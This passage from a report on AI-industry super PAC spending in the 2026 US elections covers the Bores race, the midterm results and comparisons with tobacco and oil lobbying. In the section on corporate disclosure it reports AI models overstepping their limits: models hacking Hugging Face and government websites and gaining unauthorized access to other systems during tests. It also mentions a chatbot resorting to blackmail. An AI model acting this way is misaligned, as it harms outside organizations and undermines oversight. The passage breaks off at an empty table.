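The condition only partly separates Anthropic's money from the elections. A nonprofit like Public First Action cannot have election work as its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its total spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the nonprofit spend up to a dollar from other donors on campaigns. The educational advertisements can also resemble campaigning. In one, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and urged them to call him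 about AI safeguards.

Anthropic's staff faced no such restriction on their own money. Dario Amodei gave Public First PAC $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. Much more came from donors the public cannot identify. In the second quarter, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, and about $3.3 million from Public First PAC, which must name them.

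Vlasto accused Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" of trying to buy a seat in Congress. Vlasto ignored the condition on Anthropic's gift but was right about secrecy, because voters could more easily learn who paid for most of Leading the Future's campaign spending than who paid for most of Public First's. In *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Carson said that Public First had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, and that the dispute was between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

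### Which side had spent more by late June

The side with less money on hand had spent more on federal elections by the end of June, at least by one count.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | For light regulation | For safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Transformer | $8.15 million | $3.56 million |
| June 22 | OpenSecrets, cited by Michigan Public | $23.5 million (Leading the Future only) | $16.6 million (Public First only) |
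| June 26 | Transformer, cited by Rogelberg | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

The April figures come from Transformer's tracker (2026), and the last row comes from Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). The two June counts differ on which side was ahead mainly because OpenSecrets' figure for the safety side covers only Public First's committees, while Transformer's tracker also includes independent committees that shared Public First's goals. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, put the total for 17 committees at more than $54 million on June 12 in *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026).

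Transformer's tracker does not show that the safety side has more money, because it relies on federal filings, which leave out Meta's state committees and most of the policy advertising by nonprofits. The safety groups also spent about $19 million of their $28 million on one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. In all other races combined, they spent about $9 million and their opponents about $14 million.

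### Primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Like Fairshake before it, Leading the Future said little about its own industry. Before Texas's March primary, American Mission promoted Chris Gober to Republicans as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". In Illinois, by contrast, AI and crypto groups told Democratic voters that the candidates they backed would stand up to Trump, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

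Public First did much the same. The Texas Tribune observed that its committees had generic names and that most AI super PACs' advertisements didn't mention AI. The likely reasons include that most voters distrust AI and that they care more about other issues. In a Blue Rose Research survey cited by Rogelberg, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

Leading the Future began with three wins after spending about $750,000 on Gober and roughly $500,000 each on Jessica Steinmann in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. In its first races, Public First spent $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, win narrowly, and its three Texas candidates all went to runoffs.

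In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won, and a similar amount supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost after Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him. Brown reported that the two industries "lost often" in the state, but Fairshake had the most expensive failure, spending over $10 million against the winner of the Democratic Senate primary.

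The article on Rep. Lieu's website counted 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, with two still to face voters. Public First had entered 11 races, and Bores was its only candidate to lose. It is hard to judge the power of money from these records. Transformer pointed out that Gober and Steinmann, whom Trump had endorsed, both won more than half the vote in crowded fields, so their races were never close. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win. Candidates may still be grateful for help they didn't need, and American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober. To learn whether the money changed results, researchers would have to study the few competitive races.

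### The race in New York's 12th District

The most important contested race was in Manhattan. Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator and former Palantir engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for retiring Representative Jerry Nadler's seat. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

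In November, Leading the Future promised to stop Bores, calling this payback for his work on the law. It had opposed his original bill. It accepted the weaker version that the governor signed in December but kept campaigning against him.

Think Big's first advertisement, in December, warned that AI laws such as Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Its second, in January, was about immigration. It alleged that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose deportations most voters in the district opposed. Think Big had already spent nearly $120,000 on the first advertisement and $326,000 on the second, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

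Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. His lawyers demanded that Think Big stop making "false and defamatory statements". City & State had established only that his time at the company overlapped with the contract, which was much less than the advertisement claimed. But Transformer relayed reports that weakened his own account: that he had given burnout and travel as reasons when he left, and that he had owned some Palantir stock until January 2026.

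Leading the Future's attack was odd because one of its backers, Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the Republican arm, not to Think Big. He also accused Bores of trying to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters".

Money for Bores arrived later and in larger amounts. Brown and colleagues reported for the Associated Press on June 17 that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him and that groups with some Anthropic funding had spent more than $10 million supporting him. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026), published on June 23, the day of the vote, cited Transformer's figures of $8.15 million against him and $19.4 million for him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributed roughly $13 million of the support to Public First. Most of the rest came from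 Dream NYC, which began with a large donation from one Anthropic employee, and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen created.

Some of this support was covert. Nguyen described a Politico investigation that found at least eight new social media accounts posting in favor of Bores. It also found evidence suggesting that the accounts were linked to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

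Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 5,000 votes, or 35 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Carson had said of the two candidates before the vote, "We win either way", but afterward he called the result a "tactical defeat".

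Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety rules, argued that the attacks had made Bores a serious contender. He said in Axios's *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that by March Bores was at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher, in a poll paid for by Public First Action, after $1.95 million of attack advertising and only about $600,000 of support. Public First Action had an interest in the result, but the timing supports Calvin's view that the attacks raised Bores's profile.

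Bores might have risen further if Think Big had not linked him to ICE, or might have lost badly without $19 million of support. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler and the governor, and $10 million in advertising from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. With so many influences in both directions, it is impossible to tell from the four-point margin how much effect any one campaign had.

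### Did any lawmaker change course?

The campaign to defeat Bores was also aimed at other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both networks were "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without consulting the industry. Carson compared his opponents to the Death Star and said Public First's job was to let candidates discuss AI policy without fearing those opponents.

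Scholars disagreed about how the money would influence policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that officials "may be afraid" of angering an industry with so much to spend. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought the super PACs were simply electing "kindred spirits". If Roberts is right, the money changes policy only when enough of those allies win seats and join the right committees.

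By the end of June, there was no documented case of a lawmaker dropping a bill or reversing a position on AI because of these super PACs. Leading the Future named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where it would operate, and the first three have enacted frontier AI laws since its launch. Lasher kept his position even as he watched millions of dollars go into attacks on a colleague for holding a similar one.

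Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, openly attacked AI super PACs, won his June primary for the state senate and promised to keep working on AI policy. The White House had pressed him to drop a transparency bill, so legislators who give way may be yielding to the president rather than to a super PAC.

Governor Hochul insisted on weakening the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future launched. She is the most plausible example of a politician changing course in response to the super PAC, but no evidence links her decision to it, and California's new law had given her a milder model to copy.

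Successful deterrence is also hard to observe. A legislator who decides not to write an AI bill leaves no record and may not tell even colleagues why. Researchers could compare how many new AI bills came from members with safe seats and from members who feared a primary challenge, before and after August 2025. Until someone does, the open defiance of a few candidates shows only that the threat did not deter everyone.

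Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, concluded that the crypto method "doesn’t work for AI". Carson's explanation was that nearly everyone has an opinion about AI, so the industry can't rely on a complacent public. Unlike Leading the Future, Fairshake also faced no opposing fund of comparable size. Candidates whom Leading the Future attacks can hope for help from Public First, which makes the threat of an attack less frightening even if voters don't care about AI.

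### Why tobacco and oil offer no close precedent

Tobacco companies could not have built a super PAC during their main political fights because federal courts did not clear the way for such committees until 2010. The closest parallel is the industry's alleged promise in 1998 to run ads supporting senators who voted against the McCain bill. That promise would have rewarded senators for one vote, whereas Fairshake and Leading the Future made a public example of an opponent to influence many later votes.

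Oil and coal companies have been as free as crypto and AI companies to fund super PACs since 2010. Yet histories of their campaign against climate policy concentrate on trade associations, think tanks, advertising and lobbying, and describe no comparable single-industry fund that entered both parties' primaries. The companies probably needed such a fund less, because they already had reliable allies in the states that depended on them and among Republicans in Congress. Crypto and AI were new political issues, and neither party had a settled position on them, so an early fund had a better chance of shaping both parties' positions.

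The advertising has a clearer precedent in the cigarette companies' campaign against the McCain bill, in which they avoided defending cigarettes. Viewers of those advertisements knew which bill the sponsors wanted to defeat, but Manhattan voters would have learned nothing from Think Big's second advertisement about the law that had provoked it.

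## The general election of November 2026 and the retreat from campaign spending

Leading the Future had wanted to make an example of Alex Bores, but its spokespeople said nothing when he lost the June primary. A person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores, according to a press report reposted by Encode. Encode's Nathan Calvin gave Axios his explanation for the silence: "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Calvin is an opponent of the network, but it did spend far less after June than it could afford.

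Axios reported that Leading the Future's main super PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after giving $10 million to each of its two partisan affiliates. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million combined. Both networks cut their spending in the following months, but Public First may have done so because it was short of money.

### Brockman's second gift and Altman's remark

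Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but the second half never came. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

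Ten days before that message, OpenAI had said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman had always described the gift as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules. The alliance later attributed Brockman's reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. His message supports the claim about inside pressure, since he said he regretted the effect on colleagues. It doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind about regulation, although he had said in May that he disagreed with some spending decisions by the group he had funded.

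In early October Sam Altman told Politico that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission that the spending had failed. Altman spoke a month before the general election, and most candidates backed by either network had already won their primaries. He was therefore probably judging the money by something other than wins. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that was embarrassing it.

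### The Intercept's analysis of contested races

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published in The Intercept on October 29, Sledge (2026) compared Federal Election Commission (FEC) records with independent ratings of how close each race was. He found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general election races rated competitive.

*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, reports that by October 26 Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it in races that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive. Public First had spent $1.1 million, all of it in the preceding few days.

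The 5 percent is easy to misread, because it appears to be a share of all the networks' spending, including $50.7 million on primaries:

Leading the Future in contested general election races: 0.31 × $7.4 million = $2.3 million

Both networks in all races: $50.7 million + $7.4 million + $1.1 million = $59.2 million

Share: $2.3 million ÷ $59.2 million = 3.9 percent

If all of Public First's late money also went to contested races, the share rises to 5.7 percent. The low share therefore reflects heavy spending in the spring as well as caution in the autumn. The 31 percent is a better measure of that caution. Leading the Future put more than two-thirds of its general election money into seats that were not close, and the only candidate it backed in a contested race was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

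Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may be right, but a fund with allies in both parties had reasons to avoid these contested races in any year. They decide which party controls Congress, so helping one side win them makes enemies on the other. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who wins, and money spent there can have more effect.

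The networks' advertising was also better suited to primaries. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, promoted Ben McAdams in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm praised Chris Gober for being part of the MAGA movement. A network can run such conflicting messages more easily in primaries, where the electorates are separate, than in a general election, when voters from both parties see the same advertisements.

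### Payments through two Delaware companies

The public could identify the donors of most of Leading the Future's money but not its final recipients. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission, the Republican arm, paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. The payments covered advertising production, media placement, consulting and much else.

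The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the FEC on May 5, when the sums were much smaller. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the two recipients as shell companies that hid how the super PACs spent their money. By that date, 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern and 94.4 percent of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge, according to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The two companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that they gave mail centers as their official locations.

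The legal argument is that a political committee may not use a shell company to avoid naming the businesses that do the work. It depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge passed most of the work to established firms. The Campaign Legal Center infers that they did because the companies were new and supposedly provided many different services. The inference is reasonable but untested. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal.

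The Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real vendors may have wanted to avoid attention for working against AI regulation, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. Either motive would make the arrangement less serious than a front group with secret donors, because knowing who paid for an advertisement is more useful to voters than knowing who edited it.

The FEC is unlikely to rule soon, because it needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and NOTUS reported in May that it had had fewer than four for more than a year. The complaint doesn't seem to have changed the network's behavior, since its reported payments to each company had more than tripled by late October.

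### Results in safe and contested seats

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Lindsey Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. White gives a lower figure for the race, nearly $4.1 million, which includes spending on Graham's primary runoff.

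*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the crypto and AI industries' committees won every race whose outcome was never in doubt. They did much worse in contested seats. The table uses the race-by-race results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, and leaves out the crypto money.

| Race | AI-related spending | Did that side win in November? |
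|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1m to $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |
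| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
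| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Yes |

The Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Alliance and Leading the Future lost all six of these races, while groups that favor stricter rules were on the winning side in three of their four races.

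White's most quoted totals combine AI with crypto, so they are a poor guide to AI alone. The two industries' super PACs lost nine of the twelve contested races called by that morning and spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against former senator Sherrod Brown in the Ohio Senate race.

Brown won, which weakens any AI super PAC that relies on lawmakers' fear, even though the money spent against him did not come from the AI networks. Fairshake, the crypto network whose method Leading the Future copied, had claimed credit for his defeat in 2024, which was the most persuasive warning to other politicians. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have much less reason to be afraid.

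### Why a high win rate says little about influence

Fairshake's spokesman gave a newsletter a more flattering figure, saying the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and in 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Suppose that the money had no effect at all, that favorites always win, and that each competitive race is a coin toss. Fairshake should then expect:

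(74 × 1) + (18 × 0.5) = 83 wins in 92 races, or 90 percent

In White's breakdown, 84 of the candidates Fairshake backed won, or 91 percent. That is one more than would be expected if the fund had no influence. By chance alone, the number of wins in competitive races would differ from the expected nine by at least two almost half the time. A fund can also raise its win rate by backing more candidates in safe seats. If Fairshake had backed another hundred certain winners, its rate would have risen to 96 percent without changing the result of any election.

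Leading the Future's primary record, 25 winners among 28 candidates, has the same weakness. But money given to a candidate who is sure to win can still influence what that candidate does in office. White says crypto super PACs spread small sums among likely winners partly to reward loyalty. If that works, the effect will appear in members' votes and the bills they sponsor, not in election results.

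Public First gave its own flattering account, calling the general election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost. Public First's candidate in Alabama was among them, even though his district had been redrawn to favor Republicans.

### Other reasons the candidates lost

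Every losing candidate in the table is a Republican, and Republicans lost widely in 2026. Democrats took the House and Senate and were on track for full control of at least five battleground states' governments, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026). Republicans also lost where White lists no AI money, as in the Texas Senate race, and $81,000 is far too little to have decided a Senate election in Kansas.

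Elon Musk also failed to keep Congress Republican, despite spending an estimated $474 million. That was six times what all the AI super PACs spent, according to The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). His failure makes the AI networks' losses look less unusual. The article concludes that grassroots candidates proved money can't buy elections, but one party's defeat in one election can't prove that.

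Anger about data centers probably contributed to the results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this anger helped Democrats win key races. On election day, voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Andrews used the issue against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. The poll may overstate the effect, because the Guardrails Alliance paid for it and people often overestimate how much one fact would change their vote. Voters also may not know which candidates received help, since most of these super PACs have bland names and advertise on other subjects. South Carolina is the most likely place for the money to have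 hurt the candidate it supported, because Andrews was already tying Graham to the industry.

Some of these candidates may also have been weak before anyone helped them. Graham, a sitting senator, needed a runoff to win her party's nomination. Super PACs often spend the most on allies who are in trouble, so the candidates they back most heavily can lose even when the spending helps. This explanation fits Susan Collins less well, because she had held her Maine seat for decades.

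After the primaries, White was unsure whether the industries' defeats came from a backlash against technology money or from strong opponents. She thinks November brought a clearer answer, but the results don't separate the explanations well, because a backlash, a Democratic year and weak candidates would all have produced the same losses. The national swing probably explains most of them, with data centers as one of several causes of the swing. A better test would compare Republicans who had AI money with Republicans in equally close races who had none.

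### The money that remains

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. In the summer its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its resources would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Super PACs can keep unspent money for the next election. Hunt's statement sounds like a plan for more than one election, but the group's intentions since November are less clear.

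Public First's spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said before the vote that Leading the Future was "going dark" and that "its biggest backers are walking away". The second claim is true of the Brockmans but not of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have each given $25 million. Without new donors, the network will depend mainly on the founders of one venture capital firm and will find it harder to claim to speak for the whole industry.

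Public First said it was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation", but its super PACs had little money left by the summer. Its nonprofit can give them more, though not from Anthropic's gifts, which came with a ban on election use. Those gifts can pay for advertisements about legislation, as can the money in Leading the Future's nonprofit. Because the new Congress is about to take up federal AI rules, both networks have good reason to spend more through their nonprofits.

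## Which tobacco and fossil fuel tactics the AI industry already uses

By December 2026, AI companies and their investors had clearly used four of the nine tactics in this comparison, and four others in a weaker or more doubtful form. "Partial" means that the actor, mechanism or purpose differs from that in the tobacco and fossil fuel cases.

| Tactic | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting evidence of harm | Partial | Investors who oppose regulation call the risk of extinction unscientific, but leading developers publish evidence of danger themselves |
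| Voluntary codes in place of law | Partial | Six companies signed a voluntary accord in 2026, but the president did more than they did to present it as an alternative to law |
| Lobbying | Present | OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 |
| Campaign money | Present | Leading the Future spent millions against Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's frontier AI law |
| Preemption | Present | Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws |
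| Front groups | Partial | Super PACs with bland names ran advertisements that didn't mention AI, but public filings name most of their donors |
| Discrediting critics | Present | A leader of Leading the Future accused Bores of trying to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters" |
| Legal pressure on critics | Partial | OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it, but did so in a real lawsuit and gave a reason connected to it |
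| Laws against those who shun the industry | Absent | No known law or bill penalizes banks or contractors for refusing to deal with AI companies |

The four clear matches are weak evidence that the industry resembles tobacco, because many other industries lobby, fund campaigns, seek preemption and insult their critics. Cigarette companies became notorious mainly for manufacturing doubt, hiding behind other groups and making promises they didn't expect to keep, and the evidence about AI companies is most mixed on these three tactics. The absence of anti-boycott laws is easier to explain, since companies that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers have had little reason to fear lenders' disapproval.

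### A search for regulatory capture in 100 news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of conduct. It lists 27 mechanisms that can help companies capture regulation, in five categories: influencing officials directly, conflicts of interest, market power, evading the law, and shaping knowledge and public debate. A search of 100 news articles for these mechanisms found 249 instances.

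Attempts to shape knowledge and debate were the most common category. Evasion of the law came next, and covered violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor laws. In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found arguments that they thought served to justify capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing "the AI race", ranked third, and arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12 articles.

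The choice of articles affected these results. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from a set their own experts had collected because the articles concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. In a summary on their website, the researchers describe all 100 articles as coming from around these events, but in the paper they say this only of the 75.

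Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the experts' set and 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 percent of the experts' set and 5 percent of the Reuters articles. The Reuters sample is fairer, but it measures how often journalists report a practice rather than how often companies use it. Hundreds of organizations were lobbying on AI during those years, but a routine meeting with a legislator seldom makes the news.

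The labels also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one had labeled a partnership between Mistral and a German defense company as economic coercion of a government, but they decided to count only explicit threats. A different pair of readers might have reached a total well above or below 249.

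Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether any mechanism changed a rule. They also count the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a justification for capture, without testing whether the claim was true of the rule in question. Their list is most useful for including conduct that the nine tactics leave out, such as officials owning shares in companies they oversee. It has no separate entries for preemption, front groups or anti-boycott laws. The articles end in March 2025, before the moratorium and the super PACs.

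### Contested evidence

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee created doubt mainly by choosing which questions scientists studied. AI companies may have even more power over research. Drawing on earlier studies, Birhane and colleagues describe how companies pay for doctoral programs, employ academics who still publish under their universities' names, and sponsor leading conferences on the harm that algorithms do. The companies also control much of the data and computing power that independent researchers need.

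This dependence could discourage unwelcome research without anyone intending it to. But tobacco companies deliberately funded research to cast doubt on a known harm, as their own files showed. No comparable documents have emerged from an AI company, and some research at AI companies, such as Anthropic's finding that a chatbot could resort to blackmail, has strengthened the case for regulation.

The clearer attempts to dispute the evidence come from investors. Marc Andreessen called the fear of human extinction from AI unscientific, and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a bill whose critics called the harms it aimed to prevent speculative. This partly meets the test, because a funder of the political campaign attacked the evidence behind a restriction. But unlike the cigarette companies, which disputed deaths that researchers had already counted, Andreessen was disputing a forecast.

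Companies also dispute evidence that their products have already caused harm. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) cites a case in which plaintiffs accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products. In March 2026 the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. The case concerned social media, and any defendant may challenge evidence in court, so the parallel is loose. But it suggests that a technology company may discuss distant dangers freely and still resist evidence that could make it pay damages now.

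### Have AI companies hidden what they know?

Judge Kessler found fraud because the cigarette companies publicly denied what they knew in private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the same history to argue for early disclosure. In the 1960s the companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs and fought stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits exposed what the companies knew, but only after decades of illness that better information might have prevented. The report recommends requiring AI developers to publish safety information, having outsiders check it, and protecting whistleblowers.

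The California report also says it is not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. It notes that many AI companies have asked for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is not yet clear whether their conduct will match their promises.

So far, the leading AI developers have disclosed much more about their products' dangers than cigarette companies did. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, withheld much of its data on cigarette smoke.

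These companies still decide which tests to run and which results to publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, told colleagues that their team was torn between rigorous analysis and serving as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had accused the company of suppressing research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegations.

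Events in 2026 tested the companies' openness more severely. That summer OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also reached Australian government websites and tried to hack a US Department of Education website. In September Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

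Politico then asked Sam Altman whether he knew of more such behavior that was not yet public. He replied that "we are in the process of disclosing more incidents" but that he knew of nothing else as severe (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). He said some cases involved security flaws, so OpenAI gave the affected organizations time to fix them and often let them decide whether to go public. He also said many companies would not report lesser incidents, such as a model logging in with a password someone had posted online.

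Altman's explanation is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Cigarette companies had no such reason to hide cancer data, since keeping it secret protected no smokers. But his explanation justifies secrecy only until the flaws are fixed. Until OpenAI publishes the remaining cases, the public has only his word that they are less serious.

OpenAI may also have ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is accurate, it shows recklessness rather than deception. OpenAI's conduct would resemble the tobacco case more closely if the executives had believed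 the warnings but told the public that the tests were secure.

The dispute over three fired researchers concerns disclosure more directly. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

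The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In the Politico interview, Altman declined to discuss the case but said OpenAI still believed in working with outside testers and expected confidentiality.

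Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company can have good reasons to protect security details even from an evaluator it trusts. But an evaluator who hears only what managers approve can do little to check them. The evidence of suppression is clearer in a tobacco case. Victor DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that Philip Morris had stopped him and a fellow scientist from publishing their finding that rats would press a lever for nicotine, and had closed their laboratory in 1984.

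No public evidence shows that an AI company has knowingly denied a major danger for years, as the cigarette companies did. This should count only somewhat in the industry's favor, because the tobacco files stayed secret for about four decades and the leading AI companies are much younger than that.

### The White House accord and other voluntary codes

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems. Each company also promised to have an independent auditor assess the controls and to set up a board committee to review the results.

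*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any way to enforce it. In early December the companies agreed on the first deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment |
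|---|---|
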